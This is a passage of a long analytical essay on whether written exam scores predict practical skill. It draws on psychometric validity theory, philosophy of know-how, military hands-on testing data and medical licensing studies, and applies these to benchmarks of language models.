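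The spindle-speed question has both problems. It omits the clamping, the feed and the stopping, and a candidate who doesn't know the formula can still answer correctly by eliminating implausible options. A tester can deal with guessing by requiring a written calculation, and with memorised answers by changing the numbers, but neither change tests the omitted skills.

Irrelevant factors can also lower a score. In a 1975 paper, Messick gave the example of a spelling test by dictation. A child who gets the words wrong may not have heard them properly or may not have been trying, so it is premature to report that the child can't spell them, though correct to report that the child failed to. Llama 4 Scout's low score with Korean instructions calls for the same caution, because it was probably due in large part to the format of the model's replies.

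Messick lists threats to an interpretation, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes what it takes to make a positive case for one. The paper deals with constructs, which are attributes such as anxiety or intelligence that a test is supposed to reflect but that no single observation defines. To claim that a test measures such an attribute, a researcher must place the attribute in a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other attributes and to observable things. These laws yield predictions, and the claim gains support as the predictions come true.

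Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This alone could mean that the test measures academic ambition. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness and 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency after painful electric shocks. They have almost no correlation with social class or career goals, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Both the correlations and the lack of correlation support the anxiety interpretation, because together they rule out rival explanations.

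In a network for machining skill in apprentices, written scores should rise during training, agree with marks on the practical task, and be associated with fewer scrapped parts in later work, even among apprentices who read equally well. For language models, one prediction might be that those with higher exam scores ruin fewer workpieces when each controls the same robot. Another might be that extra training on exam questions improves a model's drilling as well as its answers. Researchers could test the second prediction much more easily on models than on people, because they can copy a model and train only one of the copies.

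Agreement with other written tests is easier to obtain but is much weaker evidence of practical skill. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers claim it measures general intelligence because models that do well on it also do well on other benchmarks. If the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the agreement counts against IntelliBench. All of them might simply reflect how much computation went into training each model. Similarly, finding one common factor behind many exam scores would not show that the factor extends to drilling.

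When a prediction fails, the failure alone doesn't show why. If a robot controlled by a high-scoring model breaks the drill, the exam may be a poor measure of skill, the theory connecting knowledge with drilling may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed because the gripper slipped. Cronbach and Meehl describe these possibilities for tests in general, and advise users not to rely on a test as a measure of a construct until its predictions fit the data well.

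Their method demands more than is needed to check a single hole. They designed it for attributes that have no adequate criterion, and a hole has one, which is whether a gauge fits. The network becomes useful when someone claims that a machine has a machinist's competence, because a tester can check only a small sample of the jobs that competence covers.

### The dispute over giving human tests to models

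Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests specifically for AI. They compare using human tests to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They argue that test developers calibrate a psychological or educational test on a particular human population, and that outside that population, the questions may not relate to the trait being tested in the same way, and the trait may not exist in the same form.

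The formal requirement is measurement invariance. Let X be the answers to a test, ξ the trait, y a particular level of the trait and g a group. With F for the distribution of answers, the condition is

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

In words, test-takers with the same level of the trait should have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

The drilling question fails this condition if the trait is skill at drilling. People who have never drilled a hole will rarely know how to get to 796, while current text-only models can do the calculation reliably, though they have no skill at drilling either. The two groups are equally unskilled but have very different chances of a right answer. If the trait is knowledge of the formula, the condition may well hold, since anyone or anything with this knowledge should usually get the answer. The question can therefore be a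 fair test of whether models know the formula, even though it is useless for testing whether they can drill.

This limits the case for a complete stop. Much of Sühr and colleagues' detailed evidence concerns personality questionnaires, where it is persuasive. Human averages on a five-point scale are often near the middle, and many questionnaires pair statements that score in opposite directions, so a model that gives the same reply to every statement can end up with a normal-looking personality. No similar scoring artefact makes 796 the right answer. The correct answer to a question of technical fact does not depend on the population, although the conclusions one may draw about the test-taker do.

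Sühr and colleagues also warn of false certification. They argue that reports of models passing the bar exam encouraged misplaced trust, and they mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. The incident illustrates the gap between answering legal questions and doing legal work. It is weak evidence about the effect of exam results, because they do not show that the lawyers trusted the model because of its exam score.

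*Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) gives rules for adapting human cognitive tests. By default, a direct comparison should test models and people under the same conditions, so a model gets instructions if people need them, and gets no worked examples if people do well without any. Researchers should also check whether the model can reach answers through shortcuts that aren't available to people. These rules would improve most comparisons between models and examinees by making their answers comparable, but equal test conditions do not give a model hands-on training.

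Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with Sühr and colleagues that researchers shouldn't simply apply human tests to models, but they believe the methods for validating those tests transfer well. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, goes further and recommends human psychology as the starting point for theories of what models can do. People will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend, so a definition that starts from that sense is less likely to mislead them. The nomological network for models may turn out to differ from the human one, and researchers can find out comparatively easily because they can give the same model any number of tests.

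Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach to Kane's because Kane's includes too little about what a construct such as reasoning means. That objection matters less for practical skills. People broadly agree on what it means to drill a hole properly, and the uncertainty is about whether exam results carry over to the workshop, which Kane's approach handles well. Broader claims, such as "can do a machinist's job", do need a definition first. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities*, Cooper, Corvi and colleagues make this the first stage of measurement, in which researchers turn a loose background concept into a precise one before they design a procedure to measure it. For the machinist's job, that would mean stating whether the AI system has to set up the work, notice faults and respond to emergencies.

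### Knowing how and knowing that

The measurement argument doesn't settle whether the gap between exam results and practical skill is due only to how people write exams. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a reason to think that an exam with questions on clamping, feed and chatter would not cover the whole skill, however long it was.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued against the view that to act intelligently is to consult a rule and then follow it. People can also consult rules well or badly, because they have to pick a suitable rule and see how it applies. If every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, that consultation would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin. He concluded that knowing how to do something cannot consist in knowing that certain propositions are true. In an earlier address, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagined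 a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tip he can think of. The poor player may memorise them all and still play badly. Similarly, an apprentice may be able to write that one eases the pressure before the drill breaks through, and still ease it too late every time.

Language models, like machinists, can have know-how in Ryle's sense. Working out a spindle speed is something one can do well or badly, and a model that gets it right whatever numbers it is given has shown that it can do it. But Ryle's argument gives a reason to doubt that having this ability means being able to drill, however many rules about drilling the model can state.

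Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disputed the distinction in *Knowing How* (2001). They noted that "She knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammatical structure as "she knows where to find a bicycle", which clearly reports knowledge of a fact. On their account, a person knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows to be a way for her to ride. They answered the regress by arguing that someone who opens a door by turning the knob uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, without needing to consult that knowledge first.

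Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, but their account doesn't imply that a written exam can test every skill. A person who can't ride may watch a cyclist and correctly think "that is a way for me to do it". They don't count this as knowing how to ride, because they require the person to grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly in the way that guides action. Choosing the right option on paper doesn't show that anyone grasps a fact in this way. They also accept that someone can know how to do a thing without being able to do it. In their view, a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play. John Koethe objected in *Stanley and Williamson on Knowing How* (2002) that the practical mode of presentation relies on the know-how it was meant to explain. Whether or not he is right, on either theory a correct written answer doesn't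 guarantee that someone can drill a hole well.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, focused on what people can put into words. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he explained that cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall, and that for a given angle of lean, the curvature they need is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride. He summed up the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". In his other well-known example, a carpenter hammering a nail concentrates on the nail and uses sensations in the palm to guide the blows, without attending to the sensations themselves. A machinist who feels through the lever that the drill is about to grab relies on the same kind of tacit knowledge.

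Tacit knowledge is a problem for written exams because their questions and model answers contain only what somebody could put into words. It is less of a problem for machines in general. A microphone can pick up the frequency of chatter, and a sensor can record the force on a drill even if no machinist can describe it. A robot might learn from such recordings, or from its own attempts, without anyone describing the skill. Polanyi's argument is therefore an argument against treating text as a complete record of a craft, and it leaves open what a machine could learn from other sources.

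The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans studied people who seem to be in much the same position as a model that passes an exam. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as its practitioners do. Collins had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists without doing any of their research. As a test, he and a physicist in the field answered the same technical questions, and nine other specialists compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which was the physicist, and two picked Collins.

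This shows that people can talk fluently and expertly about work they can't do. It doesn't show that this is common, and most machinists surely have both the talk and the skill. The parallel with language models is also incomplete, because Collins acquired his expertise through long conversation with physicists, and he and Evans rank what people learn from reading alone below it. A multiple-choice exam doesn't test interactional expertise, since the candidate never has to converse with an expert who can ask follow-up questions. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than Collins's performance, which itself gave nobody a reason to let him adjust a detector. Someone with interactional expertise can still advise practitioners or review their plans.

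### What a failed exam shows about a machine

Kane concludes with some confidence that human candidates who do badly on a licensing exam lack critical competencies and are therefore unlikely to practise adequately. He allows for exceptions, but the reasoning is sensible because a lawyer or machinist has to draw personally on the knowledge the exam tests.

A machine may be able to do a task without being able to answer exam questions about it. A computer-controlled drilling machine can make thousands of accurate holes, but it would score zero on any written exam. Much of the competence belongs to the programmer who chose the speed and the worker who clamped the metal. A suitable speed has to come from somewhere among the people and equipment, but it doesn't have to come from the component that was tested. A language model that fails a question about cutting speed might direct a robot whose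 controller contains a table of cutting speeds. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, might learn a good feed rate from demonstrations and be unable to state it.

A failed exam counts against a machine only if the machine depends on the language model for the missing knowledge. In that case the failure is a serious warning, because a robot that gets its drill speed from a model that omits π will run the drill more than three times too fast. If the model passes and the robot still breaks the drill, the engineers can start by checking the clamp and the feed, since the arithmetic is probably right.

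## How well written tests predict hands-on performance in people

People trust written exams partly because they believe that those who know more about a job usually do it better. Researchers can check this by giving the same people a written test and a performance test. The US armed forces did so in one of the largest studies of job performance.

### Soldiers who took both tests

The Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement Project grew out of a scoring error. From 1976, the US armed forces selected recruits with a multiple-choice test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery. In 1980, the Department of Defense told Congress that a wrong formula had inflated the lower scores, and that about 250,000 people had enlisted who would not normally have qualified. Congress asked how these recruits were performing. The department had no good answer because it had largely assumed that aptitude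 scores were related to job performance, so it launched the project to find out.

More than 15,000 troops in about 30 entry-level jobs took part, according to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a scientific committee's review of the project. For each job, researchers chose about 15 tasks from a list of 300 to 400 and broke them into steps. An examiner watched and scored each soldier. Examiners had to be trained not to intervene, because former supervisors tended to correct mistakes and demonstrate the right method. The Marine riflemen's test site had seven indoor and seven outdoor stations. Each man spent at most half an hour at a station and could not see or hear the others from there.

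In many of the jobs, soldiers also took a written test of job knowledge. The National Research Council gives the following correlations between written and hands-on scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Job | Service | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine gunner | Marine Corps | 0.61 |
| Administrative specialist | Army | 0.57 |
| Radio teletype operator | Army | 0.56 |
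| Mortarman | Marine Corps | 0.55 |
| Radioman | Navy | 0.54 |
| Rifleman | Marine Corps | 0.52 |
| Assaultman | Marine Corps | 0.49 |
| Tank crewman | Army | 0.47 |
| Medical specialist | Army | 0.46 |
| Infantryman | Army | 0.44 |
| Motor transport operator | Army | 0.43 |
| Machinist's mate, engine room | Navy | 0.43 |
| Cannon crewman | Army | 0.41 |
| Machinist's mate, generator room | Navy | 0.39 |
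| Military police | Army | 0.37 |
| Vehicle and generator mechanic | Army | 0.35 |

The average is 0.47. Mechanics, whose work is probably the closest in the table to a vocational trade, have the lowest figure, and clerks and radio operators are near the top. But machine gunners have the highest figure, so the table does not simply separate desk jobs from manual ones. All four Marine Corps jobs reach at least 0.49, and some of the variation may come from differences in how each service built its tests.

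Measurement error lowers all these figures, because a soldier's hands-on score depends partly on which 15 or so tasks the test happens to include. The standard correction divides the observed correlation r by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of written test × reliability of hands-on test)

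For the engine-room machinist's mates, the hands-on test had a reliability of 0.72, and the council assumed a reliability of 0.85 for the written test. Correcting for measurement error in both tests raises the correlation between them from 0.43 to 0.55. The psychologist John Hunter obtained values as high as 0.80 by also correcting for how employers select workers, but the council says such large adjustments depend on strong assumptions. An employer judging one applicant from one written score should use a correlation that is not corrected for error in the written test, because the applicant's score contains that error.

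### What a correlation of 0.5 says about one person

Suppose written and hands-on scores correlate at 0.5, slightly above the average in the table, and follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each set of scores forms a bell curve. Someone in the top half on the written test then has a two-in-three chance of being in the top half on the hands-on test.

Let W be the written score and H the hands-on score, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

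H = 0.5W + 0.87E

where E stands for everything in the hands-on score that the written score does not predict. The factor 0.87 is √(1 − 0.5²), which keeps the standard deviation of H at 1. If W and E are independent and normal, a plot of one against the other is a round cloud of points, equally dense in every direction from the centre. People in the top half on paper occupy half of the cloud, a sector of 180 degrees. Those among them who are also in the top half in practice occupy a sector of 90 degrees plus arcsin(0.5), which is 30 degrees. The probability is therefore 120/180, or two thirds. For any correlation r,

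P(top half in practice, given top half on paper) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If written and practical scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 333 of the 500 people in the top half of 1,000 on paper are also in the top half in practice. Chance alone would put 250 there. That proportion is 67%, compared with 61% for the mechanics' correlation of 0.35 and 71% for the machine gunners' 0.61. At a correlation of 0.5, even someone who scores one standard deviation above the mean on paper, higher than 84% of the others, has a 28% chance of being below average in practice.

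These odds are useful to an employer who hires thousands of people, but too poor for deciding that one particular person can safely work alone. Being in the top half also does not mean being competent. The project's researchers designed the tests to spread soldiers' scores out, so they avoided tasks that everyone would pass or everyone would fail. The National Research Council objected that the scores therefore showed how soldiers compared with one another, but not whether any of them were good enough.

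### How selection distorts the figures

Every soldier in the study had already passed an aptitude test and finished training. Scores usually vary less among people who got through a selection than among all applicants, and this shrinks the correlation. Psychologists call this range restriction.

Suppose the correlation among all applicants is 0.5, and an employer hires only the top half on the written test. The standard deviation of written scores among those hired falls to u = 0.60 of its former value. The correlation among them is then

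r_hired = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

which comes to 0.33. Nothing about the link between knowledge and skill has changed. The people whose poor scores went with poor work are simply missing from the data.

Selection can even reverse the sign of a correlation. A garage might hire applicants with low written scores only if they did very well in a trial shift. Among the mechanics it hired, those with lower written scores could then be better at the job.

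The usual remedy is to estimate how much the selection narrowed the scores and adjust the correlation upwards. In the military data on general aptitude and hands-on performance, this raised the median correlation across 23 jobs from 0.26 to 0.38. The correction is only as accurate as the information about the selection. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reviewed meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on how well hiring tests predict job performance. They concluded that their field had been making this correction wrongly for decades.

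About 80% of the studies tested people who were already employed, and employers had rarely used the test under study to hire them. Sackett and colleagues show that selecting people on some other basis narrows the range of test scores very little. If that basis correlates with the test at 0.5 or less, the standard deviation of the scores usually stays above 0.90 of its original value. Earlier researchers had nevertheless corrected these studies with a much larger factor, taken from studies of applicants whom employers had selected with the test itself.

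The revision lowered most of the well-known estimates. Compared with a widely cited 1998 summary, the estimated correlation with job performance fell from 0.48 to 0.40 for job-knowledge tests, from 0.54 to 0.33 for work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, and from 0.51 to 0.31 for tests of general mental ability. For job knowledge, part of the change comes from better data. The old figure came from a 1972 report on tests for the petroleum industry, whereas the new one pools 59 studies of tests written for the job in question. The average observed correlation was 0.31, and correcting for the unreliability of the performance measure gives 0.31/√0.60 = 0.40.

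Other specialists dispute the new approach. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* argues that the vast majority of studies on existing employees need a correction, and that many contain the information to make it. Sackett's team reply in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they support correcting where that information exists, but that studies often don't record how the employees were originally hired. The two sides disagree about how far above the observed 0.31 the true figure lies, but neither argues that it is near 1.

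The figures of 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.33 for work samples don't establish that written tests predict job performance better, because the figures come from different studies of different jobs. Job performance was also often measured by supervisors' ratings, which are a doubtful measure of manual skill. In the nine Army jobs of the military project, ratings correlated only 0.18 to 0.28 with the hands-on tests, much less than the written tests did. A supervisor may reward knowledge, effort or friendliness, and may rarely see the person work.

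Results also vary considerably around these averages. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the correlation between job-knowledge tests and job performance has a standard deviation of 0.13 between settings, and would be below 0.23 in about one setting in ten. The paper adds that these tests do not generally suit entry-level jobs whose skills people learn after hiring, because they work for candidates who have already had some chance to learn the job.

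### From exam results to patients

In *The Assessment of Clinical Skills/Competence/Performance* (1990), the American medical educator George Miller proposed sorting such evidence into a pyramid with four levels. At the bottom, a student "knows" the facts. At the second level, the student "knows how" to use them, for example by working out a diagnosis from a written case. At the third, the student "shows how" by examining a patient, or an actor playing one, in front of an examiner. The top level is what the doctor "does" in ordinary practice, without being graded.

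Multiple-choice questions test the lower two levels. The military's hands-on tests reach "shows how", and the project deliberately stopped there, measuring how well soldiers could do a job and leaving out how well they usually did it. The Air Force also tried something in between. Its examiners asked people to explain how they would carry out a task, sometimes with the equipment in front of them. These interviews correlated 0.81 with hands-on scores for air traffic controllers and 0.54 for jet engine mechanics. A controller's job consists largely of talking and deciding, so describing the task is already close to doing it. (The interviews and hands-on tasks were parts of the same test, which may have raised both correlations.)

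In medicine, researchers can study how licensed doctors perform in practice, because hospitals record what happens to patients. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked scores on the US medical licensing exam to the records of 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania. The patients had been in hospital with a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease, under the care of 1,744 physicians. After adjusting for differences between patients, physicians and hospitals, they found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%).

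About 2.7% of the patients died, so 6% lower odds would reduce the death rate to about 2.5%, or one to two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. That reduction is well worth having if it is causal, but we can infer little from it about any individual doctor. Patients of physicians who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of US graduates, a larger difference than the one associated with a standard deviation of exam score. Differences between physicians accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the risk of death, compared with 12% for differences between hospitals. Whether a patient dies depends on the illness, the nurses and the equipment as well as the attending doctor, so even a perfect test of doctors could not have predicted deaths well.

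Range restriction applies here too, since doctors who never passed the exam have no patients, and Abulela and colleagues say their result probably understates the true link. They present the result as evidence for the extrapolation step in Kane's scheme. The study came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which holds the exam data and uses such research to support the exam. Patients were not randomly assigned to doctors, and although the study adjusted for how ill the patients were, high scorers may have had better colleagues or easier cases in ways the records don't show.

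Evidence from other exams mostly points in the same direction. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared certification exam scores with ratings given at the end of hospital training as predictors of patient outcomes for newly trained hospital doctors in the United States. Higher exam scores were associated with better outcomes, but the ratings were not, according to *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), an announcement by the American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs the exam. Ratings from people who had watched these doctors work for years were therefore less informative than a written exam. This resembles the military result for supervisors and is a good reason not to dismiss tests just because they are written.

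Asemu, Yigzaw and colleagues (2024), in *Does higher performance in a national licensing examination predict better quality*, followed 56 anaesthetists in Ethiopia for a month and reviewed the records of 911 surgical patients. Anaesthetists with higher scores on the multiple-choice licensing exam had fewer patients with critical incidents, such as dangerous changes in blood pressure, but their scores did not predict whether they met safety standards or how satisfied patients were. The study reports 18% lower odds of an incident for each extra percentage point on the exam. That would mean more than 80% lower odds for one standard deviation of 8.5 points, which seems too large to be true. The analysis standardised the scores first, so the 18% may apply to a whole standard deviation.

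How well an exam predicts complaints against doctors depends on which skill it tests. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors who had taken a Canadian exam in the 1990s that observed how they dealt with patients. Patient Care Online's *MDs with Poor Communication Skills Prime Targets for Patient Complaints* reported that doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 38% more upheld complaints, or about 1.2 more per 100 doctors each year. The doctors' scores on a multiple-choice test were also related to complaints overall but, according to Wellbery in *Tips from Other Journals*, not to complaints about communication or quality of care.

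### Where the correlation comes from

A correlation between written and hands-on scores does not require that knowledge of the answers produces the skill. A common cause is enough. Suppose a single factor C, some mixture of ability, training and practice, correlates at 0.7 with the written score and at 0.7 with the hands-on score, and the two scores have nothing else in common. Their correlation is then

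r = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

which is close to the military average. An apprentice who spends a year at a lathe learns the feel of the metal and also picks up the vocabulary, the usual speeds and the reasons for the safety rules. A bright and diligent apprentice will do more of both.

The military data support this account. Average hands-on scores rose with time in service at every level of aptitude. They also rose with aptitude at every stage of service, and the highest aptitude group did slightly better in its first year than the lowest did after more than three. The Army also gave its soldiers a second written test, limited to what they had learned in training classes. In seven of nine jobs, this test predicted hands-on performance less well than the job-knowledge test, which also covered things that soldiers learn on the job. For military police, the correlation with hands-on performance was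 0.14 for the training test and 0.37 for the job-knowledge test. One likely reason is that scores on the job-knowledge test partly reflected practice.

A good written score is evidence that a person has practiced the work, but not that a language model has, because the model can get the answers from other people's descriptions of it.

The formula for people gives absurd results when applied to software. If a database contains the answer key to the Army mechanics' written test, and a perfect score is two standard deviations above the soldiers' mean, then a correlation of 0.35 gives the database a 77% chance of being a better-than-average mechanic. The arithmetic is correct, but the correlation describes trained soldiers, and neither a database nor a far more capable language model belongs to that population.

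### Whether a model could have a common cause of its own

One could argue that exam scores and practical performance may have a common cause in models too. Training with more data and computation tends to make a model better at many things at once. The same general ability might help it answer a question about a faulty engine, plan the repair and direct a robot to carry it out. Exam scores would then predict practical performance across models, much as they do across soldiers, though for different reasons.

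This is a reasonable hypothesis, and human data can't refute it. But human data also can't show how large the correlation is in machines, so researchers would have to measure it there. A correlation across models would only rank them, without showing that even the best was competent.

Among Marine riflemen, scores on a written aptitude composite correlated 0.51 with hands-on land navigation, 0.13 with shooting live rounds and 0.02 with throwing grenades. The gap between navigation and shooting is partly due to less consistent scores on the shooting test, but after correction for the reliability of the hands-on tests, the correlations are still about 0.60 and 0.19. These results suggest that general ability helps more with tasks that take a lot of reasoning, such as finding one's way with a map, than with tasks that depend more on control of the body, such as hitting a target.

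A model's general ability might therefore carry over well to diagnosing a fault or ordering the steps of a repair, but much less to making the movements the repair requires. A robot's makers can also train its movements further without changing its exam score. Two robots could run the same language model and get the same mark on the mechanics' written exam, even if only one of them can start a bolt without crossing the thread.

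## Whether exam scores track other scores across models

If a general ability of this kind exists, models that do well on exams should also do well on other tests. Researchers have looked for this pattern across hundreds of models, but they have mostly compared exam scores with scores on other written questions and on work done at a computer.

### Questions that are hard for people and for models

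Someone who can answer the hard questions in an exam can usually answer the easy ones too, so we can use a person's score to estimate how they would do on questions the exam left out. The same reasoning works for a model only if roughly the same questions are hard for models as for people.

García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, tested this on the exams that Spain uses to select candidates for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They gave 839 valid multiple-choice questions from the January 2026 exams to 12 model configurations. These were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, with two prompts for each of the six. The best configuration answered 94.8% correctly. For each question, they compared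 the share of human candidates who got it right with the share of configurations that did. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for people and models.

The models' high scores partly explain the low correlation between which questions are hard for models and which are hard for people. All 12 configurations correctly answered 668 of the 828 questions with complete data, so those questions tie as the easiest for models, however hard the candidates found them. García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that share people's difficulties but are better across the board. The simulation produced a correlation of 0.63, with a range of 0.59 to 0.66. The real correlation is clearly too low for high scores alone to explain, so some questions must be hard for models for reasons that matter less to people.

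Pictures are probably one of these reasons. The odds of a right answer were about two thirds lower on questions with an image, even when the model received the image, and almost nine tenths lower when it did not. A model that gets 95% of text questions right would therefore get about 86% of image questions right with the image and 68% without it. The models received images only in the medical exam, so the gap between 86% and 68% may partly reflect differences between exams. Only 58 of the 839 questions had an image, so this weakness hardly affects the overall score, but it would matter much more to someone who wanted a model to read X-rays or technical drawings.

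Superficial clues do not explain the models' high scores. García-Hidalgo and colleagues trained a simple program to pick answers based on features such as the length and position of the options, and it got 34.4% right, about the same as always choosing the longest option. When the models made mistakes, they chose among the wrong options roughly in proportion to how popular each was with human candidates, but they often missed different questions than the candidates did.

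Newer models have made exams like these even less useful for comparing the best systems. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol matched the answer key on 171 of 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish medical exams. Several other models also disagreed with the key on the remaining question, so the key may be wrong. This benchmark is clearly saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them.

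When scores are near the maximum, a model's rank can depend on a few questions, some of which may be defective. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all 12 of its models missed. One referred to a figure that the data set did not contain, and another had a garbled correct option. The paper recommends reviewing such questions, since no clinician has yet confirmed the errors.

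### Whether right answers survive a change in the question

A model that knows the answer to an exam question should still get it right when the options change. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) collected over 38,000 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, and altered about two thirds of them in four ways. Many of the original questions listed numbered statements and offered combinations such as "1, 3 and 4". In the altered version, the model had to name the true statements itself. Other questions lost options such as "C and D are correct", so the model had to mark every right answer. In a third group, "None of the answers is correct" replaced the right option. The last group had no options, so the model had to write an answer.

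The best model under this harder test, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 percentage points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. Lasik and colleagues found little evidence that it had memorised the originals and concluded that ordinary multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence.

However, some of this drop would probably occur in people too. Suppose a doctor judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time. The chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With the original options, a doctor who misjudges one statement will often notice that no option matches and think again. The altered score better reflects how a model performs without such help, but a 30-point drop does not mean that the model lacked the relevant knowledge on 30% of the questions.

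Written answers are also harder to grade than multiple-choice ones. Lasik and colleagues used another language model to grade them, and asked medical experts to check a sample of 743. The model accepted 270 and the experts 220, so the automatic grading was somewhat lenient.

An earlier experiment, *None of the Others* (2025), used only the third alteration, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 92.5% of its original value, depending on the model and the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more than 85%. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 lost the least on the English questions, although it had started well below the leaders, so the alteration changed the models' ranking. The researchers attribute the large drops to memorisation, but they also suggest that models had learned that "none of the others" is rarely the right option. A model could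 have that test-taking habit and still know the subject well. These models are old, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current ones.

Changing the format can also make a model look worse than it is. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy, and a program grades their answers by exact match. On nine questions, the paper reports 107 cases in which a model answered wrongly even with the relevant rule in the prompt. Rerunning the models with a list of permitted answers reduced this to 16. Most of the apparent reasoning errors were mismatches between the models' wording and the grader's.

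A right answer can also hide a mistake. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested freely downloadable models on 108 questions from the Spanish medical exam and had them explain their view of each option. Correct answers frequently came with a false reason for rejecting one of the other options, and the models were no less confident in these cases. An exam gives full credit for such an answer, but a doctor who reads the explanation could learn something untrue.

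Medical exam questions also describe patients far more tidily than hospital records do, since a record may contain years of mostly irrelevant notes. Giving the same models both exam questions and real records would show whether scores on one track scores on the other. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper on medical benchmarks by Alaa and colleagues as showing that high benchmark scores do not predict real-world performance. If the correlation were weak among leading models, a hospital could not use the exam to choose between them. This would not prove that medical knowledge is useless on the ward, because the correlation could be weak simply because the models' scores fall within a narrow range (range restriction).

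### What whole benchmarks have in common

To compare many benchmarks at once, researchers use factor analysis. Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If models that do well in one column tend to do well in all the others, one number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the table. That number is called a factor, and each benchmark has a loading, which expresses how strongly its scores depend on the factor:

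score = loading × factor + remainder

All scores here have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 on a single factor correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the parts of the scores not captured by that factor are still correlated among some benchmarks, such as those that resemble office work, a second factor is needed to describe the correlations. Factors summarise the correlations between benchmarks but do not by themselves explain why they occur.

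*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this method to the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, as of 6 July 2026. The data cover 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks, but the main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12. Eight benchmarks test things like scientific knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. The other four resemble paid work at a computer, and include GDPval, which compares the documents and other work that models produce for professional tasks.

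Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The work-like benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. At the average correlation, a model in the top half on one benchmark has about a 79% chance of being in the top half on another. The equivalent chance for soldiers' written and hands-on tests is about two thirds.

Zhu compared the table of scores with random tables of the same size to decide how many factors it needs. The comparison used eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation each pattern accounts for. The strongest pattern in the real scores had an eigenvalue of 9.53, above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second had 0.91, below its random threshold of 1.57. By this test the table needs only one factor, so the work-like benchmarks do not have a separate one.

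Much of this factor could reflect when models were released rather than general intelligence, because newer models tend to do better at everything. A developer might train its next model on more textbooks and more office tasks, and its scores on exams and office tasks would both rise even if neither kind of training helped with the other. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. In a three-factor version of the analysis, removing the effect of date lowered the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true change could be zero.

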